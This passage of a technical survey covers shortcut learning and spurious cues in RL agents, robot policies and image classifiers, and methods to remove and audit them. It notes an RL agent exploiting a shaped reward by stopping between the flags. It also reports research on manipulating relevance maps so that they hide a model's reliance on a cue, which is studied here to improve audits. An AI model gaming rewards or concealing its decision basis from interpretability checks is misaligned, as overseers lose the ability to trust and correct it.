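| CGGT | Reward | Object masks from the simulator | New scenery only |
| GABRIL | Demonstrations | Human gaze | Display of the previous action |
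| Chen and colleagues' method | Correct answers and clicks | Object outlines and button boxes | None |
| EASE | Reward | Boxes drawn by other models | Masked evidence, no planted cue |

### Cutting a feature out of a trained agent

Researchers can also edit an agent after training. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) edited a PPO agent that had learned CoinRun from reward. They made a good agent worse on purpose to check that they had correctly identified the features it used to see particular hazards. The edits were not meant to correct a shortcut.

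They first calculated how much each activation in a middle layer contributed to the agent's value estimate, and grouped these contributions into a few directions. One direction responded to buzzsaws, another to enemies moving left. To remove a direction v, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix. This is close to the projection that Anders and colleagues used on classifiers, except that it sets the component along v to zero instead of to a typical value.

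Hilton and colleagues ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused its failures. The last row shows the original agent in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
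| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly increased the failures it was supposed to cause. Failures involving right-moving enemies also rose after the second edit, perhaps because enemies can change direction. These results are much stronger evidence than a relevance map alone, because the researchers predicted a specific change in behaviour and then measured it.

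The edits only partly blinded the agent to its hazards. Removing the buzzsaw direction caused only about 39% of the extra failures that making buzzsaws invisible did. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered, so the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. An edit meant to remove a spurious cue could likewise leave the agent partly able to detect it.

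As with projection in classifiers, the agent needs further training to learn a better cue. Hilton and colleagues ask whether editing can improve agents as well as degrade them.

The method also depends on finding features that people can recognise. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, two researchers judged 84% of the features interpretable on average, compared with 20% for agents trained on only 100 levels, though these judgements were subjective. The agents trained on 100 levels also completed nearly all of their training levels but only about 63% of new ones, so editing was hardest to apply to the agents that most needed correcting.

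## Changing the training environment or the reward instead

Penalties and edits try to change how a network reaches its decisions. The main alternative leaves the network alone and makes the shortcut less profitable. If a cue misleads the agent in a share α of training episodes, and following it costs C in each of them, then a policy that follows the cue loses

α · C

per episode on average, compared with one that does the task as intended. When α is zero, the two policies earn the same. Once α is above zero, ordinary training for reward favours the intended policy, and nobody has to find out how the network uses the cue.

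### Moving the coin in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

An agent that ignores the coin bumps into it fairly often. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, less than four percentage points above the rate expected if it only ran into the coin in passing. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that their agents earned almost the same reward as before, so they had probably collected the coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agents did better than an agent blind to the coin, so the coin may have influenced them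 a little.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Changing 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and changing more helped further. The incentive at 2% was tiny, because if an agent that ignores the coin misses it in 41% of the changed levels, as in the replication, it loses about 0.02 × 0.41 × 10 ≈ 0.08 points per episode.

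Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin moved. Training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to collect them wherever they appeared. Agents in mazes needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the usual corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The CoinRun agents also show how a relevance map could have misdirected a correction. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept going right in all 114 trials that reached the wall, so the policy's actual rule was "move right", not "go to the wall". The value estimates suggested the second rule, because they were highest at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, and gradient maps of the value highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.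 Penalising the wall's relevance to the value estimate might therefore have left the policy's rule unchanged, whereas moving the coin works against both rules.

### When misleading cases are too rare

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show why changing a few levels may not be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. They prove that if α, the fraction of changed levels, is no larger than ε, this policy can still be one that follows the cue everywhere. Training may find a better policy anyway, as it did in CoinRun, but this isn't guaranteed.

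The language models that searched the web whenever they saw a misleading tag needed far more counterexamples. Yang and colleagues varied the share of tagged training questions that were paired with the search tool. The shortcut was clear at 80% and above, even though a fifth of the tagged questions contradicted the cue at 80%. It largely disappeared at 70% and below. A likely reason is that C was small, since a needless search barely affects the answer, whereas missing the coin loses the whole reward. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold holds for other cues.

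One way to increase α without knowing the cue is to search for levels where the agent has high regret:

regret = best possible return in a level − the agent's return in that level

If an agent loses everything in 2% of levels, its average loss is only 0.02, but its regret in those levels is 1. A program that picks levels by regret will keep choosing them until the agent improves. It won't keep choosing levels that nobody can solve, because the best possible return there is also low, so regret is low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

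In the grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the proxy goal. Regret-based methods were more robust but still failed in some cases, because they did not always find the policy that the theory describes. The guarantee also requires a simulator that can produce levels where the cue misleads, and a reward that is correct in those levels.

### What earlier training leaves behind

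An agent that already has a shortcut may keep it through further training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then trained 96 of these agents to find a second object. In tests with pairs of objects, these 96 agents still valued features of their first goal, even features that the second goal lacked.

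Brown and Young model an object's value as the sum of weights on its features. Training raises the weights of the goal's features until the goal's value reaches a target. In a simplified version where the target is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn, training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" weights of 0.5 each. A red ring then already has a value of 0.5 because it is red, so further training on it adds 0.25 each to "red" and "ring".

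| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red ring only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent keeps its preference for crosses, and its existing preference for red halves what it learns about rings. The real agents showed both effects. In these runs, the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so preferring crosses never reduced the agent's reward. Retraining should therefore put the old cue in misleading places instead of just leaving it out.

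The study used one type of network, one kind of task and a single training run per sequence. The order of the two stages seems to matter less than their content, because a version of the model that ignored order predicted preferences almost as well.

It is hard to predict which feature an agent will rely on. Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape than on colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in another maze, where agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So it is safer to vary every feature that might serve as a cue.

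### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Many robot models learn by copying recorded demonstrations, so there is no reward to change. The recordings can be changed instead, because a cue that doesn't predict the demonstrated action doesn't help the model copy it. Existing recordings often contain cues that do predict the action. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot model given no instructions succeeded at 44.6% of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received instructions, so the scene alone was mostly enough to identify the task.

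Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trace this to how researchers assemble large datasets. Open X-Embodiment, with over a million episodes, combines many separately collected sets. Each has little variety, and the sets barely overlap, so the camera angle can reveal which set an episode came from and therefore which tasks are likely. For two sets with no overlap, the link between angle and task, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

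4 / (D + 4)

where D adds up the entropy, a measure of variety in bits, of the angles and tasks within each set. With one angle and one task per set, D is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common angles and four equally common tasks per set, D is 8 and the link falls to 1/3. However, the angle still reveals the set perfectly, so variety only dilutes the link. Removing it requires the sets to overlap.

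Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with π0, a large pretrained robot model. They trained the model on one object filmed from camera A and another filmed from camera B. When they swapped the cameras, it succeeded in 20% of attempts. Adding demonstrations of a third object, filmed from both cameras, raised this to 75% and eliminated the shortcut in their tests, even though neither original object was filmed from its other angle. Without new demonstrations, adding generated images of each original scene from the other angle raised success to 55%.

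More variety can also make things worse. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. One model's success with swapped angles fell to zero.

Rebalancing a fixed dataset can help if some recordings already break the correlation behind the shortcut. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull out a book horizontally or vertically, and each motion usually appeared with a particular background colour. The Cupid method identified the demonstrations that caused failures, mainly horizontal pulls against a white background, and the robot reached 84% success after rebalancing.

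Gerigk and colleagues developed another option, task scrubbing, for robots that follow a visual cue instead of their instructions. During training, a small classifier learns to identify the task from the image features, while the vision part of the network learns to make this difficult. The image features become unreliable for identifying the task, so the robot learns to use the instruction. For comparison, the researchers also penalised attention to the image. The table gives success rates in simulation with the camera angles swapped, and the share of attempts at the wrong task in brackets.

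| Model | No correction | Attention penalty | Task scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% (0%) | 67% (0%) | 73% (0%) |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 4% (45%) | 56% (0%) | 64% (0%) |
| π0 | 0% (99%) | 3% (68%) | 48% (0%) |
| π0.5 | 0% (100%) | 0% (79%) | 28% (28%) |

The attention penalty worked on the smaller models but mostly failed on π0 and π0.5. Scrubbing also failed in one of π0.5's three training runs and reduced the model's success rate with the original angles from 66% to 45%.

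Scrubbing needs no new demonstrations, but it does need task labels. Gerigk and colleagues chose the scrubbing strength partly based on success on swapped angles, and it is unclear how to set it without such tests. All their experiments used only two tasks at a time.

### Rewards that favour the wrong behaviour

Varying the environment doesn't help if the reward favours the wrong behaviour. Delfosse and colleagues wanted the Kangaroo agents to rescue the baby instead of punching monkeys. They added a reward for moving along the route to the top, which runs left on some floors and right on others, and a smaller reward for moving up. Their object-centric agents then completed the level.

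On any one floor, walking back and forth earns nothing overall under this reward, because each step back cancels the reward for a step forward. The first reward they added in Skiing lacked this protection. Skiing gives a large bonus at the end for the gates passed, which is hard to connect to earlier moves, so they added a reward at every step based on the skier's horizontal distance from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, where it could keep collecting the reward without finishing the run.

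Adding a reward for downhill speed fixed this. The final agents scored an average of −6,530, compared with −23,004 for agents without guidance, −17,098 for random play and −4,336 for people. The researchers had also removed some inputs, so the rewards may not explain the whole improvement.

An extra reward can also correct reliance on a spurious cue, provided that following the cue doesn't earn the reward. Yang and colleagues rewarded their models for using a tool only when the question needed it. Needless searches fell almost to zero, and accuracy was at least as high as for models trained without the tag. In Pong, however, an agent can earn the reward for staying near the ball by following the spurious cue.

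### Starting from task knowledge

Another approach keeps the game's reward but gives the agent a better starting point. Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, first train separate policies for subtasks such as climbing. Hand-written logical rules choose among these policies, and the agent's network trains alongside them. The combined policy is

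π = β · π_rules + (1 − β) · π_network

where a gate sets β, the weight on the rules, in each state. For DQN and C51, the rules instead generate the stored play that the network learns from. After pretraining, the network can continue with ordinary training and no longer needs the rules.

The table shows how often agents reached each floor in Kangaroo. The PPO agent with rules still used them during this test, while the pretrained DQN and C51 agents did not.

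| Agent | Floor 2 | Floor 3 | Floor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, DQN or C51 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules and subtask policies alone | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| PPO with rules | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| DQN or C51 after pretraining | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The scores cast some doubt on the idea that Kangaroo's reward is faulty. Pretrained DQN agents averaged 114,665 points, compared with 14,822 for ordinary DQN agents, which never left the bottom floor. In this version, where the level restarts after the agent completes it, climbing seems to earn far more than staying at the bottom. The ordinary agents may therefore have failed because they never discovered the better strategy. Extra information was not enough to solve this problem, since PPO agents that also received the object data used by the rules never reached the third floor.

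In Seaquest, however, all three methods scored lower after pretraining than with ordinary training. Ye and colleagues suggest that poor rules or subtask policies may be the cause. Writing the rules and training a policy for each subtask takes considerable knowledge of the game.

### Choosing between this route and a relevance penalty

Changing the environment is usually the better choice when a simulator can easily separate the cue from the task. It works for cues that a mask cannot label as irrelevant, such as the agent's own location in policy confounding. In that case, some episodes could start with the agent beside the door without the key. Changing the environment also preserves useful inputs. Freezing Pong's opponent in some training games would weaken the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball while leaving the paddle visible for aiming, although Blüml and colleagues used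 that variation only for testing.

The extra variety can make the task much harder to learn, as it did for the simulated arm with moving buttons. When every simulated episode takes a lot of compute, or a person has to record each demonstration, a penalty on a few marked images may require less compute or labor.

If the data is fixed and the cue always accompanies the same action, rebalancing cannot separate them. Separating them then requires other information, such as generated images, a mask or task labels. Masking and random variation are both harder when the cue is unknown, because a mask requires knowing what to ignore and random variation helps only if it happens to change the cue. Relevance maps can help identify which objects to move, even if the agent is never trained with a penalty.

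## Checking whether the shortcut was removed, replaced or hidden

A relevance penalty lowers the relevance of the penalised feature, so low relevance after training is weak evidence that the model has stopped using that feature. For example, the classifier that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph may recognise the horse itself after training with a penalty on the tag, or it may have switched to another spurious cue, such as the hurdles. It may also still use the tag even though its relevance maps no longer highlight it. Or its maps may highlight the horse while the classifier responds to something irrelevant inside the horse's outline, such as a saddle.

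The table shows how these outcomes differ in their simplest form. In practice a model can combine several of them.

| Outcome | Relevance map | Effect of changing the penalised cue | Effect of changing other spurious cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right feature | Highlights the right feature | None | None |
| Replacement | Highlights another cue | None | Large |
| Concealment | Looks clean | Large | Varies |
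| Right place, wrong reason | Highlights the right area | None | Large for cues inside that area |

### Replacement in a model with three inputs

A small calculation shows why replacement is likely. Suppose a model has to predict a quantity with variance 1, which it sees only through three noisy inputs. The true feature has noise of variance 0.1, cue A has noise of variance 0.01, and cue B has noise of variance 0.05. The noise in each input is independent. If the model is a weighted sum, the weights with the smallest squared error are

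wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / (1 + Σⱼ 1/σⱼ²)

where σᵢ² is the noise variance of input i. The values of 1/σ² are 10, 100 and 20, so the weights are 10/131 = 0.08 for the true feature, 100/131 = 0.76 for cue A and 20/131 = 0.15 for cue B. If we forbid cue A, the weights become 10/31 = 0.32 for the true feature and 20/31 = 0.65 for cue B.

The next table gives the squared error of three models. "Scrambled" means unrelated noise of equal variance replaces the cue. A model that always guessed the average would have an error of 1.

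| Model | Training conditions | Cue A scrambled | Cue B scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three inputs | 0.01 | 1.18 | 0.06 |
| Cue A forbidden | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| True feature only | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Forbidding cue A works perfectly by its own standard, since scrambling that cue no longer matters. The training error also stays low. But scrambling cue B now raises the error to

(1 − 0.32)² + 0.32² · 0.1 + 0.65² · 1.05 ≈ 0.91

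The error comes from the part of the signal the model now misses, the noise in the true feature, and the scrambled cue. Before the correction, scrambling the cue would have raised the error to only 0.06. Training won't push the model to drop cue B, because using the true feature alone would triple the training error.

The model already used cue B before the correction, with twice the weight of the true feature. Both weights grew about fourfold to make up for the loss of cue A, so their ratio stayed the same.

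Ordinary weight decay doesn't solve this, because it penalizes cues and true features in the same way. If we add 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, the weights become 0.39 for the true feature and 0.53 for cue B. Cue B loses weight only because it started with more than the true feature. If the two noise levels were swapped, the same decay would raise cue B's weight from 0.32 to 0.39.

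In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) analyse several general penalties of this kind in linear models. They point out that a penalty on the absolute size of the weights can shift all the weight from a true feature to a perfectly correlated cue. Penalties on squared weights can suppress true features along with the cue. In the example with swapped noise levels, a penalty on squared weights also increases the shortcut's weight, which contradicts their claim that such penalties never do so.

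### Cars, backgrounds and fire hydrants

The best-known evidence for replacement comes from image classifiers. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset made by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding another object beside each car. The classifier has to separate urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training images (an alley behind a sedan, for example), and so does the extra object (a fire hydrant beside a sedan or a cow beside a truck). The two match independently, so both fail to match the car in only 0.25% of the training images.

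An ordinary network was 97.6% accurate under training conditions. The next table shows how many percentage points each network's accuracy fell from its own level under those conditions when one or both cues were misleading. Every method except ordinary training uses labels for at least one cue. Group DRO concentrates on the group of images with the highest loss, subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size, and domain-independent training learns a separate classifier for each value of the cue.

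| Method | Labelled cue | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Domain-independent | Background | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Domain-independent | Both | −2.2 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

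Every method that had labels for one cue reduced the loss from that cue but increased the loss from the other by a factor of up to 3.9. The loss when both cues misled shrank in every case, though sometimes only slightly. With subsampling, accuracy rose from 28.8% to 30.7% when both cues misled, but fell from 82.2% to 32.9% when only the background did. Subsampling by object discards about 90% of the training images, which may explain part of that fall.

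Methods that guess the cue without labels had the same problem. Several of them treat whatever an undertrained network has learned as the shortcut. After one pass through the data, the ordinary network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. The extra pass changed which shortcut one such method, EIIL, corrected and which it made worse. EIIL lost 4.2 points to the background and 24.7 to the object when it used the network from the first pass, but 21.5 to the background and 6.8 to the object when it used the network from the second.

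Li and colleagues also found a natural example in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture reduced the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 49.4%. When they altered the textures of the training images to make a network rely less on texture, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, which suggests that the network relied more on the watermark. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so this difference is three pictures, which makes it much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results.

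None of the methods in the table penalises relevance, so they don't show how often a relevance penalty leads to replacement. The three-input calculation suggests that replacement can happen whenever another cue predicts the answer better than the true feature does.

Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, which trains several final layers on top of one shared network. Each final layer is trained on images altered in a different way, such as by swapping backgrounds, and a small classifier sets how much weight each layer gets. On UrbanCars, the method's accuracy fell by 2.1 points because of the background cue, 2.7 because of the object cue and 5.9 because of both together. However, the method requires knowing every cue in advance. *MiMu* (2025) also aims to correct several shortcuts at once, in transformers.

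### Why one group can get worse while the worst group improves

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers an explanation that does not require the model to rely more on the remaining cue. In a simplified linear model, the true feature and every cue that points the right way add their strengths to a score, and every misleading cue subtracts its strength. The model is right if the score is positive.

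Suppose the strengths are 2 for the true feature, 3 for cue A and 4 for cue B. When only cue B misleads, the total is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, and the model is right. If cue A is then randomised in the training data so that the model learns to ignore it, the total for the same image becomes 2 − 4 = −2, and the model is wrong. Cue B is as strong as before, but cue A no longer partly offsets it. When both cues mislead, the total improves from −5 to −2.

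Alavi proves that in this model the worst group's accuracy never falls as training randomises more cues, though other groups may get worse. Training doesn't have to randomise every cue, because the model is right in every group once the true feature is stronger than all the remaining cues combined.

Experiments with deep networks gave mostly similar results. One used bird photographs with two cues, the background and a watermark. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Randomising both during training raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%, from 66.5% with no correction. In a harder test with eight cues painted onto pictures of cats and dogs, randomising four lowered accuracy by 42.4 percentage points in groups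 where only the other cues were misleading.

A larger loss from a remaining cue therefore does not prove that the model relies on it more than before. An investigator can test this by changing the cue and comparing how much the score changes in the original and corrected models. Whether or not reliance has increased, the corrected model is more likely to fail when that cue is misleading.

### The right place for the wrong reason

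A penalty outside a marked area still lets the model use anything inside that area. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested several such corrections on chest X-rays. The networks had to detect pneumonia, and doctors had drawn boxes around its signs. Chest X-rays can be taken from front to back or from back to front. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one of these views, and in the test 90% came from the other.

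The table compares how well the networks detected pneumonia with how well their gradient maps overlapped the doctors' boxes. AUC is the chance that a network gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. An overlap of 1 is a perfect match. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. ActDiff penalises any change in the network's internal features when the pixels outside the boxes are shuffled.

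| Training | AUC | Overlap with the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Original gradient penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |

GradMask had the best-placed maps but detected pneumonia no better than guessing. It did reduce how badly the view misled the network, since the ordinary network's AUC of 0.20 is far below chance. ActDiff detected pneumonia best, with slightly less overlap than ordinary training. The exact ranking of the maps means little, because all the overlaps are low and GradMask's varied considerably between training runs, but choosing a network by its maps would have meant choosing GradMask over ActDiff, the better detector.

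The view changes how the lungs look, as well as the shoulders and abdomen, so part of the cue lies inside the boxes. Viviano and colleagues note that none of these methods is guaranteed to remove such a cue. In a synthetic test where the cue was a separate shape in a corner, better-placed maps did coincide with better accuracy. Maps are therefore more useful for checking a correction when the cue and the right feature are in different places.

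In Pong, an agent that follows the opponent's paddle could likewise have perfectly placed maps if the guidance treats that paddle as relevant.

### Clean maps that hide a cue

A map can also look clean while the model still uses the cue. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) deliberately produced misleading maps by further training image classifiers with an added loss on the relevance maps. One version aimed to make the maps highlight the border of every image. For LRP maps, this succeeded on 87.5% of test images with one network and 26.6% with another. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points on average across the manipulated networks.

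To check whether the classifier had changed, they removed parts of the picture and measured its score. Removing the regions highlighted by the original map lowered the manipulated network's score about as much as the original network's. Removing the regions highlighted by the manipulated map lowered the manipulated network's score less than removing random regions did. The manipulation had changed the map but apparently not the basis for the decision, though they report this check for only one network and one kind of manipulation.

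Correcting a model by training it with a relevance penalty has the same form, so it could also change the relevance maps without changing what the model uses.

Changing the input can also change a map. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) shows that barely visible changes to a picture can alter its map arbitrarily while the network's output stays about the same. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical reason why retraining can also change maps without changing the output. Realistic inputs make up a tiny part of all possible inputs, and a model's gradient in directions that lead away from them can take any value without changing its predictions on them.

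Suppose a Pong agent's score for "up" is ball + c·(ball − paddle), where ball and paddle are the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. If the two are always level in training, the last term is always zero, so c has no effect on how the agent plays there. But the score's gradient is 1 + c for the ball and −c for the paddle, so we can give either gradient any value by changing c.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* proposes, as one defence, keeping only the part of the gradient that points along realistic changes. In this example, the ball and the paddle can only move together, so each gets 0.5 whatever c is, and nobody can manipulate the map by changing c. But the map is also the same for an agent that follows only the ball (c = 0) and one that follows only the paddle (c = −1), so this defence removes the information needed to find the shortcut.

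SmoothGrad keeps more of that information by averaging gradients over many noisy copies of the input. Heo, Joo and Moon could still manipulate these maps, but only with a loss of around 10% in top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the model's five highest-ranked classes. Ghitu and colleagues' method, which penalises the largest gradient near each training image, also makes it harder to hide a cue.

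Ordinary penalties can hide a model's reliance on a cue even when nobody intends to deceive. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on a toy dataset with two inputs, one of them irrelevant, using a gradient penalty and no weight decay. The network's gradient for the irrelevant input was close to zero at every training point, but its decisions still varied with that input elsewhere. Strong weight decay fixed this, but it can also stop a model from learning the right feature well.

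A second experiment shows another way a small penalty can mislead. One half of each picture contained a handwritten digit, and the other half contained a colour pattern that revealed the answer. Heo, Piratla and colleagues compared the gradient penalty with training the model to withstand harmful changes to the pattern. They measured the typical gradient on the pattern, both alone and as a fraction of the gradient on the digit.

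| Training | Gradient on pattern | Relative to digit | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 | 46.2% |
| Training against bad changes | 6.7 | 0.05 | 47.6% |
| Both | Low | Low | 95.0% |

The gradient penalty made the pattern's gradient tiny, but it also shrank the digit's gradient. An investigator should therefore compare the cue's relevance with that of the correct feature, not only with the cue's earlier relevance.

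The experiment on toy data clearly demonstrates unintended concealment, and the digit experiment shows that a model can have a near-zero penalty and still have poor accuracy. Neither experiment involved an agent. An agent may be more exposed to the problem, since its actions can take it to states far from those where training applied the penalty.

### An audit after correction

An audit should compare the corrected model with the uncorrected one, using changes and controls chosen before anyone looks at the results.

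1. Repeat the intervention test on the penalised cue. The changes should be large as well as small, because a gradient penalty directly discourages only sensitivity to small ones.
2. Compute relevance with a method that training did not use. It should work on a different principle, such as hiding parts of the input. When Heo, Joo and Moon manipulated one network's LRP maps, its gradient maps were also misleading for 81% of images. Manipulating its Grad-CAM maps, which come from a late layer, misled LRP for fewer than 1%.
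3. Cluster the new maps and look for groups that weren't there before. Finding none is weak evidence of success. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, report that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with groups of very unequal size.
4. Change every other known cue, including any inside the area marked as relevant.
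5. Change several cues together.

The last step matters because cues can substitute for one another. Suppose the true feature has a strength of 3 and two cues have a strength of 2 each. If one cue is misleading, the total is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 and the answer is still right. If both are misleading, the total is 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 and the answer is wrong. In the experiment with eight painted cues, a test that counted changed predictions found no shortcut in three of five training runs, while measuring how far the score moved found all eight cues.

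For an agent, this means recording the difference between action scores as well as the chosen action. That may also reduce the number of combinations to test, which is 256 for eight cues that are each either normal or changed. With four painted cues, Alavi could predict accuracy under combined changes almost perfectly from the effects of single changes (R² = 0.996). But predicting from single changes won't work for a policy that uses the larger of two heights, since changing either height alone may have no effect.

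Relevance maps should come from two sets of states. The first is a set of recorded frames given to both the original and corrected agents, which allows a direct comparison of their networks. The second comes from new play by the corrected agent, which is necessary because a changed policy reaches new states and may create new correlations there. Researchers have tried parts of this audit on reinforcement learning agents.

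| Step | What researchers have done with agents |
|---|---|
| Penalised cue | Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent from corrected Pong agents, which never received its position anyway. Yang and colleagues tested tagged questions again after changing the reward. |
| Another relevance method | Lapuschkin and colleagues and Beylier and colleagues repeated analyses with gradients, but on uncorrected agents. |
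| Clustering | Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered maps from uncorrected agents. |
| Other cues | Blüml and colleagues tested uncorrected agents on many altered games. |
| Combined changes | Bertoin and colleagues changed the background and ground together, but neither had indicated the right action in training. |

None of these studies took one corrected agent through all five steps. A convenient starting point would be a Pong agent that can see the opponent but is penalised for relying on it. Researchers could freeze the opponent, shift it by a fixed distance, and then combine each change with a new ball colour or speed. They should also watch the agent play, since a correction can introduce a fault other than reliance on a spurious cue. In Skiing, for example, the first extra reward led the agent to stop between the flags.

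## Judging whether corrected models generalise better

A model can show no reliance on a cue in any test and still be bad at its task. For example, a Pong agent that never moves its paddle doesn't depend on the opponent, but it plays badly. To show that a correction improved generalisation, researchers have to measure performance under conditions that differ from training and rule out other reasons for the gain.

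A convincing study has five features.

1. The test removes the cue or makes it point the wrong way.
2. The results include worst-group accuracy as well as the average.
3. The comparison includes a simple method, and each method gets the same amount of tuning. The best of 50 settings will usually beat a single attempt, partly by luck.
4. Each result comes from several training runs with different random seeds.
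5. At least one test uses a shift that the correction was not designed for, since a model that no longer uses a watermark may still fail on photographs from a new camera.

Suppose a cue matches the right answer in 98% of images, equally often for both classes. A network that follows only the cue is 98% accurate on new images of the same kind. If we divide the images into four groups by class and cue, its accuracy is 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two. Its average group accuracy, in which every group counts equally, is therefore 50%, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

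### Five corrections with little data

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections under such conditions. They used five image collections, each with a known spurious cue.

- Squares: the network judges the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling: the network recognises smiles in photographs of celebrities, and the cue is the opacity of an added watermark.
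- CelebA Blond: the network recognises blond hair, and the cue is the person's gender.
- Camelyon17: the network detects breast cancer in tissue images, and the cue is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- Follicles: the network judges the maturity of ovarian follicles, and the cue is their size.

They made two versions of each collection except Follicles, which kept its natural imbalance and has 1,507 images. In the symmetric version, the cue matches the class in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, it is uninformative in one class and nearly constant in the other. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images, which are held out for choosing settings. A group in which the cue misleads has only eight training images and two validation images.

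The five corrections all started from the same flawed network for each version.

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small set with equally large groups.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network, with more weight on groups that have a high loss.
- Projection removes the cue's direction from the activations of one layer. Delzer and Bender then fine-tuned the network.
- The direction penalty discourages sensitivity to that same direction during further training.
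- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image until the network changes its answer. If a teacher judges that the right answer has not changed, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

The table shows average group accuracy on test images, with true group labels given to the methods that need them. The last two rows are averages calculated from the published results.

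| Data | No correction | CFKD | Direction penalty | Projection | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
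| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
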